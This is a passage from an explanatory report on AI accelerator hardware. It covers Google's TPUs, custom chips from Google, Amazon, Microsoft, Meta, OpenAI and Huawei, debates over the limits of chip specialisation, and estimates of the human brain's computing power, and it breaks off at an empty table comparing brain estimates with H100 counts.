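The TPU also fell far short of its peak, averaging 21 trillion operations per second across the six programs, or 23% of the maximum. Its memory supplied only 34 GB per second, so it had to perform about 2,700 operations on each byte of weights to reach its peak, and four of the programs performed far fewer. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that using the GPU's faster memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed. A larger grid would have made it slightly slower. For example, one program used a 600-by-600 matrix, which the 256-wide grid handled in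 nine pieces, taking 18 microseconds. A 512-wide grid would have needed four pieces, but each would have taken four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds.

### GPUs adopt matrix units

Nvidia soon added matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, to its GPUs, starting with the V100 in 2017. They multiply small blocks of matrices directly, so a GPU can also use each fetched number many times. In 2015, the TPU's peak rate was 33 times that of a K80 processor, although the TPU used 8-bit numbers, which would not have made the K80 faster. By 2026, GPUs had the higher peak rates. Google's fastest TPU peaks at 12.6 PFLOP/s (quadrillion operations per second) with 4-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* lists 35 PFLOP/s for Nvidia's R200 and 40 for AMD's MI455X.

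GPUs still have some overhead. *Defying Moore*, a study of specialised chip designs, mentions their large register files (the small memories that feed the arithmetic units) and their circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which neural networks don't need. But peak rates per chip are a poor measure of value. Google used an older, slower type of HBM, apparently to keep costs down, and can link 9,600 TPUs in one group, compared with at most 576 of Nvidia's current GPUs. Now that every major accelerator has matrix units, more of the difference between chips comes from their memory and how the chips are connected.

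### Google's separate chips for training and serving

Google used to alternate roughly between chips optimised for training and chips optimised for inference. In 2026 it announced one of each, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives their specifications. The last row of the table is calculated from the peak rate and the bandwidth.

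| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate at 4 bits | 12.6 PFLOP/s | 10.1 PFLOP/s |
| HBM | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Operations per byte at full speed | 1,930 | 1,170 |

The TPU 8i has a fifth less arithmetic throughput than the TPU 8t but a third more memory bandwidth. This suits decode, while training and prefill depend more on arithmetic. Each byte holds two 4-bit weights, and each weight takes two operations per token, so in decode an ordinary model performs 4 operations per byte of weights read for each user in the batch. Ignoring the KV cache, a TPU 8t would need about 480 users to keep its arithmetic units busy, and a TPU 8i about 290. Mixtures of experts need much larger batches because each token uses only a few of the weights.

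One chip with both the larger memory and the higher peak rate could in principle handle training and inference, but features that a job doesn't use still take up area and power. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by Google, gives this as a reason for making separate chips.

Google says the larger on-chip memory lets the TPU 8i hold a bigger KV cache without using HBM, but the effect is limited for long sessions. A 128,000-token session with Kimi K2.6 needs a 4.5 GB cache, so 1,024 of these chips could hold only 87 such sessions, even if they used all their on-chip memory for caches. Nearly all of the cache would still be in HBM.

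The two chips also have different networks. The TPU 8t uses a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid in which each row closes into a ring. A message moves from chip to chip, and never has to travel more than halfway round any ring. With 1,024 chips arranged 8 by 8 by 16, the longest path is

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops.

This network layout works well for training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, and each chip needs only six links however large the network grows. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to serve on it because the expert a token needs can be on any chip.

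The TPU 8i therefore uses a network that Google calls Boardfly. It puts four chips on a board and eight boards in a group, then connects up to 36 groups through optical switches. Google's diagram shows direct links between all four chips on a board, all boards in a group and all groups. A message needs at most three hops to reach the chip in its own group that has the right outgoing link: one across its board, one to another board and one across that board. It then takes one hop to the other group and at most three more inside it:

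3 + 1 + 3 = 7 hops.

This cuts the longest path by 56%. The average path in the torus is only about eight hops, so a typical message gains less. Google reports up to 50% lower delays for communication-heavy work.

Gupta and Mugazambi also report that the TPU 8t delivers up to 2.7 times the training performance per dollar of Google's previous chip, Ironwood, and that the TPU 8i delivers up to 1.8 times its serving performance per dollar. Both chips do up to twice as much work per watt as Ironwood. These are Google's best cases, so the average gain is probably smaller.

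### Little room left in precision

Some of the TPU 8t's gain came from 4-bit arithmetic, which doubled the speed of its matrix units. If the 2.7-fold gain includes that full doubling, everything else contributed only a factor of 1.35. Getting another doubling this way will be much harder in the next generation.

Epoch AI's rule is that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which implies that lower precision has made chips about eight times as fast. Two more halvings would reach 1 bit and speed chips up by at most another factor of four, but a 1-bit number can take only two values.

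Each reduction in precision also takes work to keep models accurate. The standard 16-bit format couldn't represent numbers as large or as small as training required, so Google's second TPU used BF16, which has the same range as 32-bit numbers but fewer digits. The problem is worse at 4 bits, and ServeTheHome reports that some training calculations still need higher precision. Developers can adapt models to tolerate more rounding, but Jouppi notes that even a one-in-a-billion mistake can make the news.

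### Whether specialisation pays only once

In *The Accelerator Wall*, Princeton researchers Fuchs and Wentzlaff argue that all gains from specialisation run out. There are only so many ways to arrange a given calculation on a given number of transistors, and once engineers have found a nearly optimal one, further progress has to come from better transistors. To test this, they used data on thousands of chips to estimate how much faster each chip should be because of its transistors alone, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better design.

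The performance of Bitcoin chips per unit of chip area rose 510-fold over about four years. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, which leaves only 1.7 for design. The switch from general processors to specialised chips had brought a huge one-time gain. Graphics chips followed a similar pattern. Frame rates in games rose 13- to 16-fold across several generations, and design contributed a factor of between 1.0 and 1.6.

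Neural networks were still an exception, as design had improved their performance up to sixfold on reconfigurable chips, although the latest gains on the fastest of these came from using more of the hardware. Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected a further two- to threefold improvement for image recognition on such chips by the time transistors stopped shrinking, which they expected at 5 nanometres. Manufacturing has already passed that point, as Google's 2026 TPUs are made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

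But better transistors may matter less for AI than this argument assumes. *Defying Moore* estimates how much faster a chip would run a large language model if its maker moved the same design from a 12-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one. On the old chip, arithmetic limits 64% of the work, memory bandwidth 26% and other delays 10%. The new process would make arithmetic 14.5 times as fast. Other delays would shrink by a factor of about 2.6, and memory bandwidth would stay the same. The overall speed-up is then

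1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9.

The study also simulates a specialised 12-nanometre design that outperforms Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use 7- and 5-nanometre processes. If that is right, better design can make up for two generations of transistors. The result is only simulated, though, and the gain comes largely from removing GPU overheads, which can also be done only once.

The strongest reason to expect more gains from design is that AI workloads keep changing. Bitcoin's function is fixed, whereas mixtures of experts and long reasoning created new bottlenecks, which Google designed the TPU 8i's network to reduce. Fuchs and Wentzlaff themselves recommend work on packaging and whole systems in Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers. Progress was still fast at the start of 2026, when Google Cloud reported that Ironwood chips in its data centres achieved five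 times as many useful operations as the TPU v5p, a chip two generations older. That gain combines better transistors, lower precision and better design, so the figure can't be used to determine how much specialisation contributed.

### Whether chips lock in the methods they suit

Specialised chips also influence which methods researchers try. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Hardware once held neural networks back. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but CPUs were badly suited to them. In 2012, a Google project used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

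Hooker expects specialisation to make it more expensive to try unusual ideas. Her main example is capsule networks, an image-recognition method meant to handle rotated objects better. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Chip makers have little reason to support them, because a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for methods their customers already use.

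*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that the hardware lottery can also speed up progress, by concentrating effort on methods that work on existing machines. It shares Hooker's concern about neglected alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence hardware too, because writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before they are widely available creates a market for those chips.

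Chip designs have adapted to some changes in AI research. Hooker predicted that chips would soon support more compressed weights, and 4-bit arithmetic is now standard on leading accelerators. AI chips have also remained useful through large changes in the models they run. In July 2016, simple layered networks made up 61% of the work on Google's TPUs, and LSTMs made up 29%. Transformers later largely replaced both, but they run well on the same kind of hardware because they too consist mostly of matrix multiplication.

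A method that doesn't rely on matrix multiplication would be at a large disadvantage on these chips. By the figures in *How to Think About TPUs*, one core of a TPU v4 has 65,536 cells for matrix multiplication but only 2,048 general arithmetic units. A method that couldn't use the matrix units would have to need only about 1/32 as many calculations to run as fast as one that could. Researchers might reject a method that needed a tenth as much arithmetic, because it would run about three times slower on the chips they have. Nobody knows how many good ideas have failed this way. As Hooker acknowledges, it is hard to tell whether an idea such as capsule networks would have succeeded on different hardware.

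## The chips that large technology firms design for themselves

Several of the largest users of AI chips now design their own. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Huawei all have programmes, and Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it is looking to start one, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

A custom accelerator is an AI accelerator that a company designs mainly for its own models or its own cloud, whereas a merchant chip, such as Nvidia's, is designed for sale to anyone. The company decides what the custom chip should do and how it is organised, and partners usually handle much of the remaining engineering. For its Jalapeño chip, OpenAI (2026) credits Broadcom with turning the design into a circuit that a factory can make, and Celestica with the boards and racks. Broadcom has long done similar work for Google, and Marvell and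 Alchip help Amazon's chip group, Annapurna Labs.

Google's TPU only partly fits this definition. The company first built TPUs for its own speech recognition and translation. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, Google's infrastructure chief, Vahdat (2026), writes that it now has nearly 100 TPU customers, including trading firms, retailers and universities, and lets some of them install the chips in their own data centres. Anthropic will get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. That is nearly twice the power of all OpenAI's computing in 2025.

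The TPU is best described as a custom chip that Google increasingly sells to others. Google designs it around its own needs and made it for years without outside buyers, though a TPU in a trading firm's building serves neither Google's models nor its cloud. Amazon is moving the same way and plans to sell its Trainium3 chip outside its cloud in 2027. OpenAI's Jalapeño fits the definition of a custom chip most strictly, since OpenAI has no plans to sell it. Huawei's Ascend chips fit it least well, because Huawei sells them to other Chinese companies as well as using them itself.

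### Google and Amazon

Google's programme is the largest of the six. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Newer TPUs are more powerful, so the computing capacity shipped doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That was more than OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025, although some of the delivered chips may not have been running yet.

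Google trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs, and Epoch AI estimates that these chips gave it more AI compute at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon had. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that the TPU 8i's performance "is comparable, if not surpasses" that of Nvidia's Vera Rubin, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. That can't be true of peak arithmetic speed, since the TPU 8i reaches 10.1 PFLOP/s at 4 bits and Nvidia's R200 reaches 35. Tan may have meant performance per dollar or performance on a particular task.

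Epoch AI is less confident in its figures for Amazon's shipments than in those for the other four chip designers in *AI Chip Sales*. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3 did more work per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on SemiAnalysis' public benchmark.

In December 2026 Amazon introduced Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a second chip that keeps data in SRAM, the fast memory built into a processor. Trainium3 processes the prompt, and the second chip generates the answer. Amazon says its Ergo model generates 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). The system is so far available only in a limited preview.

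Trainium4 should enter service in the second half of 2027. According to Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, Amazon promises ten times Trainium3's 4-bit compute, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory capacity. Decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, so the speedup in generating answers is likely to be closer to five times than ten. Much of the gain in compute also comes from Trainium3's low starting point. Microsoft says that its Maia 200, which performs just over 10 PFLOP/s at 4 bits, is three times as fast as Trainium3. On that basis, Trainium4 would reach roughly 25 to 35 PFLOP/s, at best about level with the Nvidia chips that Amazon already rents out.

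### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft announced its first AI chip, Maia 100, in November 2023 for both training and inference, according to ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator*. Maia 200 followed in January 2026 and is for inference only. Chowdhry (2026), in *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200, A New Inference Accelerator*, reports that Microsoft installed the chip first in two American data-centre regions and said it would serve OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Microsoft's Copilot. The company's main claim, quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft Introduces Maia 200, Its Most Powerful AI Chip Yet*, is that Maia 200 delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware Microsoft already had.

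Microsoft intends to deploy its third-generation chip, the Maia 300, in much larger numbers than the first two. In October 2026 it said it might deploy more than a million in 2027 for its internal AI services, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026). They would become the main inference system for its own products. But InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners doubt the announcement's headline tokens-per-watt figure. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft has so far made many fewer of its own chips than Google or Amazon.

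Less is known about Meta's MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator), which began as a chip for choosing the posts and advertisements that users see. Tan, whose company, Broadcom, sells Meta's custom chips, says that shipments of them are increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. But in August *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a SemiAnalysis report by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), described both Meta's and Microsoft's programmes as "not getting off the ground". Both statements could be true if Meta's volumes are growing from almost nothing. Meta is also a large customer for Google's TPUs, which suggests that MTIA doesn't yet meet Meta's needs.

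### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, a chip used only to run trained models, in June 2026 and published its first test results in August. In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), OpenAI reports that the chip handled 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt at peak throughput as the best commercial systems, with delays 1.7 to 3.6 times shorter. The per-watt comparison uses each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200 and 1,400 for its GB300. The last two columns show throughput per chip, which is throughput per watt multiplied by rated power.

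| Model (Nvidia chip) | Jalapeño, tokens/s per kW | Nvidia, tokens/s per kW | Jalapeño, tokens/s per chip | Nvidia, tokens/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (GB200) | 85,448 | 44,960 | 59,800 | 54,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 (GB300) | 19,641 | 11,781 | 13,700 | 16,500 |
| Kimi K2.5 (GB300) | 18,195 | 11,862 | 12,700 | 16,600 |

On the two larger models, a GB300 processes 20% to 30% more tokens than OpenAI's Jalapeño. The Jalapeño is smaller, with one large processor die to the GB300's two, and its advantage is in electricity use.

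Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run the full benchmark suite, and OpenAI supplied the numbers. All the tests used single requests with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, rather than the long sessions typical of agents, which put more strain on memory and on the software that manages it. Shan and colleagues consider Vera Rubin a fairer comparison than the older Nvidia chips, because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and was already reaching customers. Jalapeño generated more tokens per megawatt than Vera Rubin and about the same number per dollar. The Nvidia system used speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not, so Jalapeño probably has room to improve.

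Broadcom had started shipping the chip by September, and OpenAI planned to put a limited number of systems into service by the end of 2026. OpenAI's next goal is to deploy 100 megawatts of these systems. A pair of racks holding 128 chips draws about 160 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would power about 80,000 chips, a tenth of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in one quarter. Most of the production is planned for the end of 2027.

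### Huawei's separate supply

Huawei's Ascend chips have their own manufacturing chain because export controls cut the company off from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's.

### Escaping Nvidia's margin

People who expect custom chips to ease the compute constraint argue that the chips avoid Nvidia's profit margin, fit their owner's models better, and provide a second source of supply.

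The saving on margin can be large. In an invented example, a chip costs $10,000 to make, a seller with a 75% gross margin charges $40,000 for it, and a design partner with a 50% margin charges $20,000. A company that switches to the design partner saves $20,000 a chip, so it recovers the cost of a $1 billion design programme after buying 50,000 chips. The need for such volume explains why only very large buyers attempt it. The example also assumes that the custom chip does as much work as Nvidia's, since a buyer that needs two custom chips to replace one of Nvidia's saves nothing.

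That assumption often fails, and Shan and colleagues cite Meta and Microsoft as evidence that a lower price is not enough. Jalapeño performs well, but it only tied with Vera Rubin in the first tests, and part of its cost advantage comes from paying Broadcom's margin, which is still high, instead of Nvidia's.

Companies that avoid Nvidia still have to pay for memory. In chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while processor dies stayed at 13% to 14%, according to Epoch AI. The operating margin of SK Hynix, a memory maker, reached 80% in 2026, so a growing part of the profit in an AI chip goes to suppliers that companies can't avoid by designing their own chips.

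Large custom fleets are also expensive. Broadcom plans to work with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion went to a one-gigawatt deployment for Anthropic. At the same rate, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion.

### Fitting the chip to the models

OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, "Hardware designed for our workloads improves speed and efficiency." Jalapeño, however, is not especially specialised for OpenAI's models. Shan and colleagues call it a general inference chip, and its published results all come from open models, two of them made by Chinese companies. OpenAI says the advantage is larger on its own frontier models but has not published those measurements. The chip gains its efficiency by leaving out features needed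 only for training and by shortening the path between memory and arithmetic, which helps any large language model.

Designers disagree about how far to specialise. Amazon's Trainium3SR assigns prefill and decode to different chips, and Microsoft's Maia 300 system sends the KV cache from one group of chips to another between the two stages. OpenAI rejected this split because the balance between prefill and decode changes through the day and between product generations.

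Suppose an operator has 100 identical chips, half reserved for prefill and half for decode, and demand shifts until 70% of the work is prefill. The prefill chips can now handle only 50/70, or 71%, of the requests that a shared pool could, while more than half of the decode chips sit idle. Specialised chips would have to be 40% more efficient to make up for this. Specialising can be worth it when demand is steady, or when customers will pay extra for very fast answers. A company that designs its own chip has an advantage because it knows its traffic better than Nvidia does, but it has to predict that traffic two or three years ahead.

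### A second design from the same factories

A second supplier of chips helps a buyer negotiate. SemiAnalysis argued that customers gain from adopting the TPU "even before turning one on", presumably because Nvidia offers better terms to customers who could buy elsewhere.

Designing their own chips does much less for total supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. All four have TSMC make their processors, and so do Microsoft and OpenAI. When memory is the scarcest part, every stack that goes into a Google TPU is one that Nvidia can't use. A disaster at TSMC would stop both companies' production.

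Custom chips could still add to the world's computing capacity if they did more work per stack of memory. Jalapeño's results suggest little gain so far. Its bandwidth of 15.4 TB/s implies six stacks of the newest memory, HBM4, while a GB300 has eight stacks of the previous generation. With those stack counts, both chips produce about 2,100 tokens per second per stack on Kimi K2.5, and Jalapeño produces about 11% more per stack than the GB300 on DeepSeek R1.

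The supply of power for its data centres limits OpenAI's own growth, according to Shan and colleagues, and a chip that handles 1.5 times as many tokens per watt lets the company serve 1.5 times as many tokens from the same site. To use that advantage, OpenAI must fill the site with about twice as many chips, because each draws half the power of a GB300, and it can get them only by winning a larger share of the memory supply. Custom design therefore affects prices and which companies get the chips more than it affects how much computing power the industry can produce.

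Two kinds of chip partly escape this limit. Huawei's chips are made in separate factories, so each one adds to world supply, though Huawei is also short of memory. Chips that keep their data in SRAM don't need HBM to store it, and they are made from logic wafers, which are less scarce, but each chip holds little data. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 GB at 4 bits. If each chip had the TPU 8i's 384 MB of on-chip memory, one copy would need more than 1,400 chips. Dedicated SRAM chips can hold more, but running models on them will probably remain a premium service for customers who need speed.

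### Why companies keep buying from Nvidia

By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold roughly half of them and that its chips provided over 66% of the computing capacity in use. The average Nvidia chip was therefore about twice as powerful as the average chip from the other four. The estimate leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's small programmes. It also predates the jump in TPU shipments, so Nvidia's share may since have fallen.

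Companies with their own chips remain among Nvidia's best customers. Amazon says it has the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and will add 2 million more over the next two years. If each were only as fast as a GB300, the new GPUs would amount to 5 million H100-equivalents, a third of the world's total at the start of 2026. Amazon rents most of its capacity to customers, who ask for Nvidia chips. OpenAI also says it will keep deploying Nvidia chips widely. It needs them for training, which its own Jalapeño chip can't do, whereas Nvidia's Rubin handles both training and inference, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026) points out.

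Nvidia's other strength is CUDA, the software most developers use to program its chips. A model needs kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as attention on a particular chip. Nvidia's customers can use kernels written over nearly two decades, while a new chip has none at first.

AI is weakening that advantage. Jalapeño's original production plan did not include the three open models in the tests, but OpenAI's engineers used its Codex coding agent to get them running fast on the chip within two months. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. Shan and colleagues think this could end CUDA's dominance of the market. That may happen first at companies like OpenAI, which have their own coding models and strong hardware teams. A retailer that rents a few hundred chips has less reason to switch from software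 that already works.

Nvidia's chips also keep improving. Shan and colleagues put the performance per megawatt of a Vera Rubin rack at 5.4 times that of a GB200 rack. A custom chip that leads in its first tests must still be competitive when it reaches full production, which for Jalapeño is more than a year later.

### AI as a chip designer

OpenAI says its models helped take Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. It believes no comparable chip has been developed faster. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from when the first team members were hired. OpenAI also says that AI reduced the area of the matrix units by 10% and that of another set of arithmetic units by 8%, making room for more of them.

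It is hard to know how much of the speed came from AI. OpenAI also had plenty of money and Broadcom's experience, and it was designing from scratch, with no older software to support. Google designed, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months without AI's help, though that chip was much simpler.

Design also takes up only part of the time needed to produce the chip. Tape-out was in November 2025, working chips reached the laboratory about six months later, and most of the production is due around the end of 2027. Nine months of design are therefore followed by about 25 months of manufacturing, testing and expanding production, which faster design would not shorten. If the design would have taken 18 months without AI, the total fell from 43 months to 34, or by 21%.

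AI-assisted design should therefore mainly raise the performance of each chip. Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, while the total capacity sold each quarter has lately grown 2.5-fold a year. If every designer brought out new generations 21% sooner, with the same gain in each, performance per chip would grow 1.8-fold a year and total capacity about 2.8-fold. That is probably too optimistic, because much of each generation's gain comes from TSMC's new processes and better memory, which don't arrive sooner because a design is ready.

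AI-written software could have a faster effect because it runs on chips that are already installed. Shan and colleagues saw Jalapeño's throughput more than double at some response speeds after less than two weeks of such work. Gains of that size are typical of a new chip with immature software and can't continue for long, but they require no extra wafers, memory or electricity.

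## How much the human brain computes, and what that predicts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fiftieth of what one AI chip draws. The brain is a physical system that can do everything people do, so researchers have long used it to estimate how much computing power those abilities need.

Such estimates can confuse three quantities. The first is the brain's physical activity, the electrical and chemical signals that biologists can count at least roughly. The second is the FLOP/s needed to simulate those signals in detail. The third is brain-equivalent compute, the FLOP/s that would be enough to perform any mental task a human brain can, given the right software. That software could use any method that works, and the FLOP/s needed are probably far fewer than for a detailed simulation.

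*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses a chip to show that simulating a system can take far more computation than matching what it does. Nvidia's V100 has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles a second. A scientist who didn't understand the chip might allow one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The V100 actually performs about 10^14 useful FLOP/s, so that estimate would be about 200,000 times too high.

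Estimates of the compute needed to simulate a brain vary even more. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that it would take anywhere from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of whole groups of neurons, to 10^43, for one that follows single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most attendees placed the necessary level of detail between individual spiking neurons (10^18) and the cell's chemical reactions (10^25). The 10^25 figure is about 670 times the world's AI computing capacity in January 2026. Compute isn't the only obstacle. Biologists had mapped the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations.

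### Counting synapses and spikes

Carlsmith wrote the report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He relies most on a count of the brain's signals. Neurons communicate mainly through brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a neuron to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it releases chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight, which resembles a parameter in an artificial network. When a neuron's voltage passes a threshold, it fires its own spike.

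The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's weight to the next neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 to cover the way the effect changes over time, along with learning. This gives

- low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s
- high: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

Many older estimates used a rate of about 100 spikes per second per neuron, but the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain that. By one study's calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

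A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has only about 10^11 neurons, but the computer has to check each one many times a second, whether or not it fires. Simple models need about 100 FLOP/s per neuron and fairly detailed ones about a million, so the total is again between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

The strongest case for a higher number comes from studies of single neurons. Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict, to the millisecond, the behaviour of one large neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Their seven-layer network used about 10^10 FLOP/s. If every neuron needed as much, the brain would need 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. One possible reason the network needed so much computation is that a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive signals, do complicated processing of their own.

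The study shows that a network of this size is enough, but a smaller one might also work. The network imitated a detailed computer model of a neuron, fed with random inputs, and nobody knows how closely such models match living cells. Multiplying by all 10^11 neurons overestimates the total, because about 80% of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and most of those are small cells with few connections. If only the 16 billion or so neurons of the cortex needed this much computation, the total would be 1.6 × 10^20.

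There are also reasons to expect a lower number. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain seems to use many of them to carry the same signal, a redundancy that computers don't need. In one study, the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varied in only about ten independent ways. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing overall, and considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. But neuroscientists have not reached a consensus, and Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low estimates.

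### Scaling up from the eye

Another method finds a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, measures the machine's compute and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends its output to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. In Moravec's experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations, and people can distinguish about ten images a second. The retina therefore needs

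10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 calculations per second.

The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. Moravec rounded this to 100,000 and arrived at 10^14 for the whole brain.

Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina also adjusts to different light levels and anticipates where a moving object will be. Artificial networks that predict its spikes would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina. Scaling that up to a whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on whether one scales by mass, energy, neurons or synapses.

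These networks probably use more computation than they need. One of them uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. An efficient image classifier can identify the main object in ten larger colour photographs per second using half as much computation.

Carlsmith also scaled up from image classifiers to the brain and got between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The result depends on how much of the brain's visual system classifies objects, which is close to a guess. Carlsmith compares estimating this to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces.

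### The limit set by heat

Physics offers a possible upper limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, that is

(1.38 × 10^-23) × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10^-21 joules.

With 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, the brain can therefore erase at most

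20 / (3.0 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

An 8-bit FLOP turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least 8 bits. A perfect computer using as much power as the brain could therefore do about 8 × 10^20 of these operations per second.

This doesn't strictly limit the brain, because a computation that keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs needn't erase anything. Engineers have tried for decades to build such reversible computers, which require extremely precise hardware. The brain shows no sign of computing reversibly. A single spike releases at least ten billion times kT of energy, although it carries very little information.

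The physicists Carlsmith consulted mostly relied on this wastefulness, not on Landauer's principle itself. One can make a similar estimate from ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the project, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to achieve as much as one FLOP does. If so, 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. Carlsmith thinks there is a less than 10% chance that matching it requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

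### Moving and storing information

Much of a computer's work is also moving data, so some researchers have compared brains and computers on communication instead of arithmetic. One test for supercomputers measures how many links of a huge random network a machine can follow per second. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* treats synapses as the links and counts each spike that crosses a synapse as one link followed. By that measure, the brain follows between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 links per second, while the best supercomputer of the time followed 2.3 × 10^13.

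A sample of eight supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they followed per second. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the ratio depends on engineers' design choices, and evolution may have produced a different ratio in the brain. Carlsmith gives the result little weight.

The brain's memory may be harder for machines to match than its arithmetic, which might need only one chip. Measurements suggest that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits. At about one byte each, the brain's synapses hold 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, so holding as much would take between 7 and 75 racks.

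### Comparing brains with chips

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. The table shows what each estimate of the brain's compute implies, assuming 1,000 watts per chip.

| Brain-equivalent compute (FLOP/s) | H100s needed | Power | Thirty years of operation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
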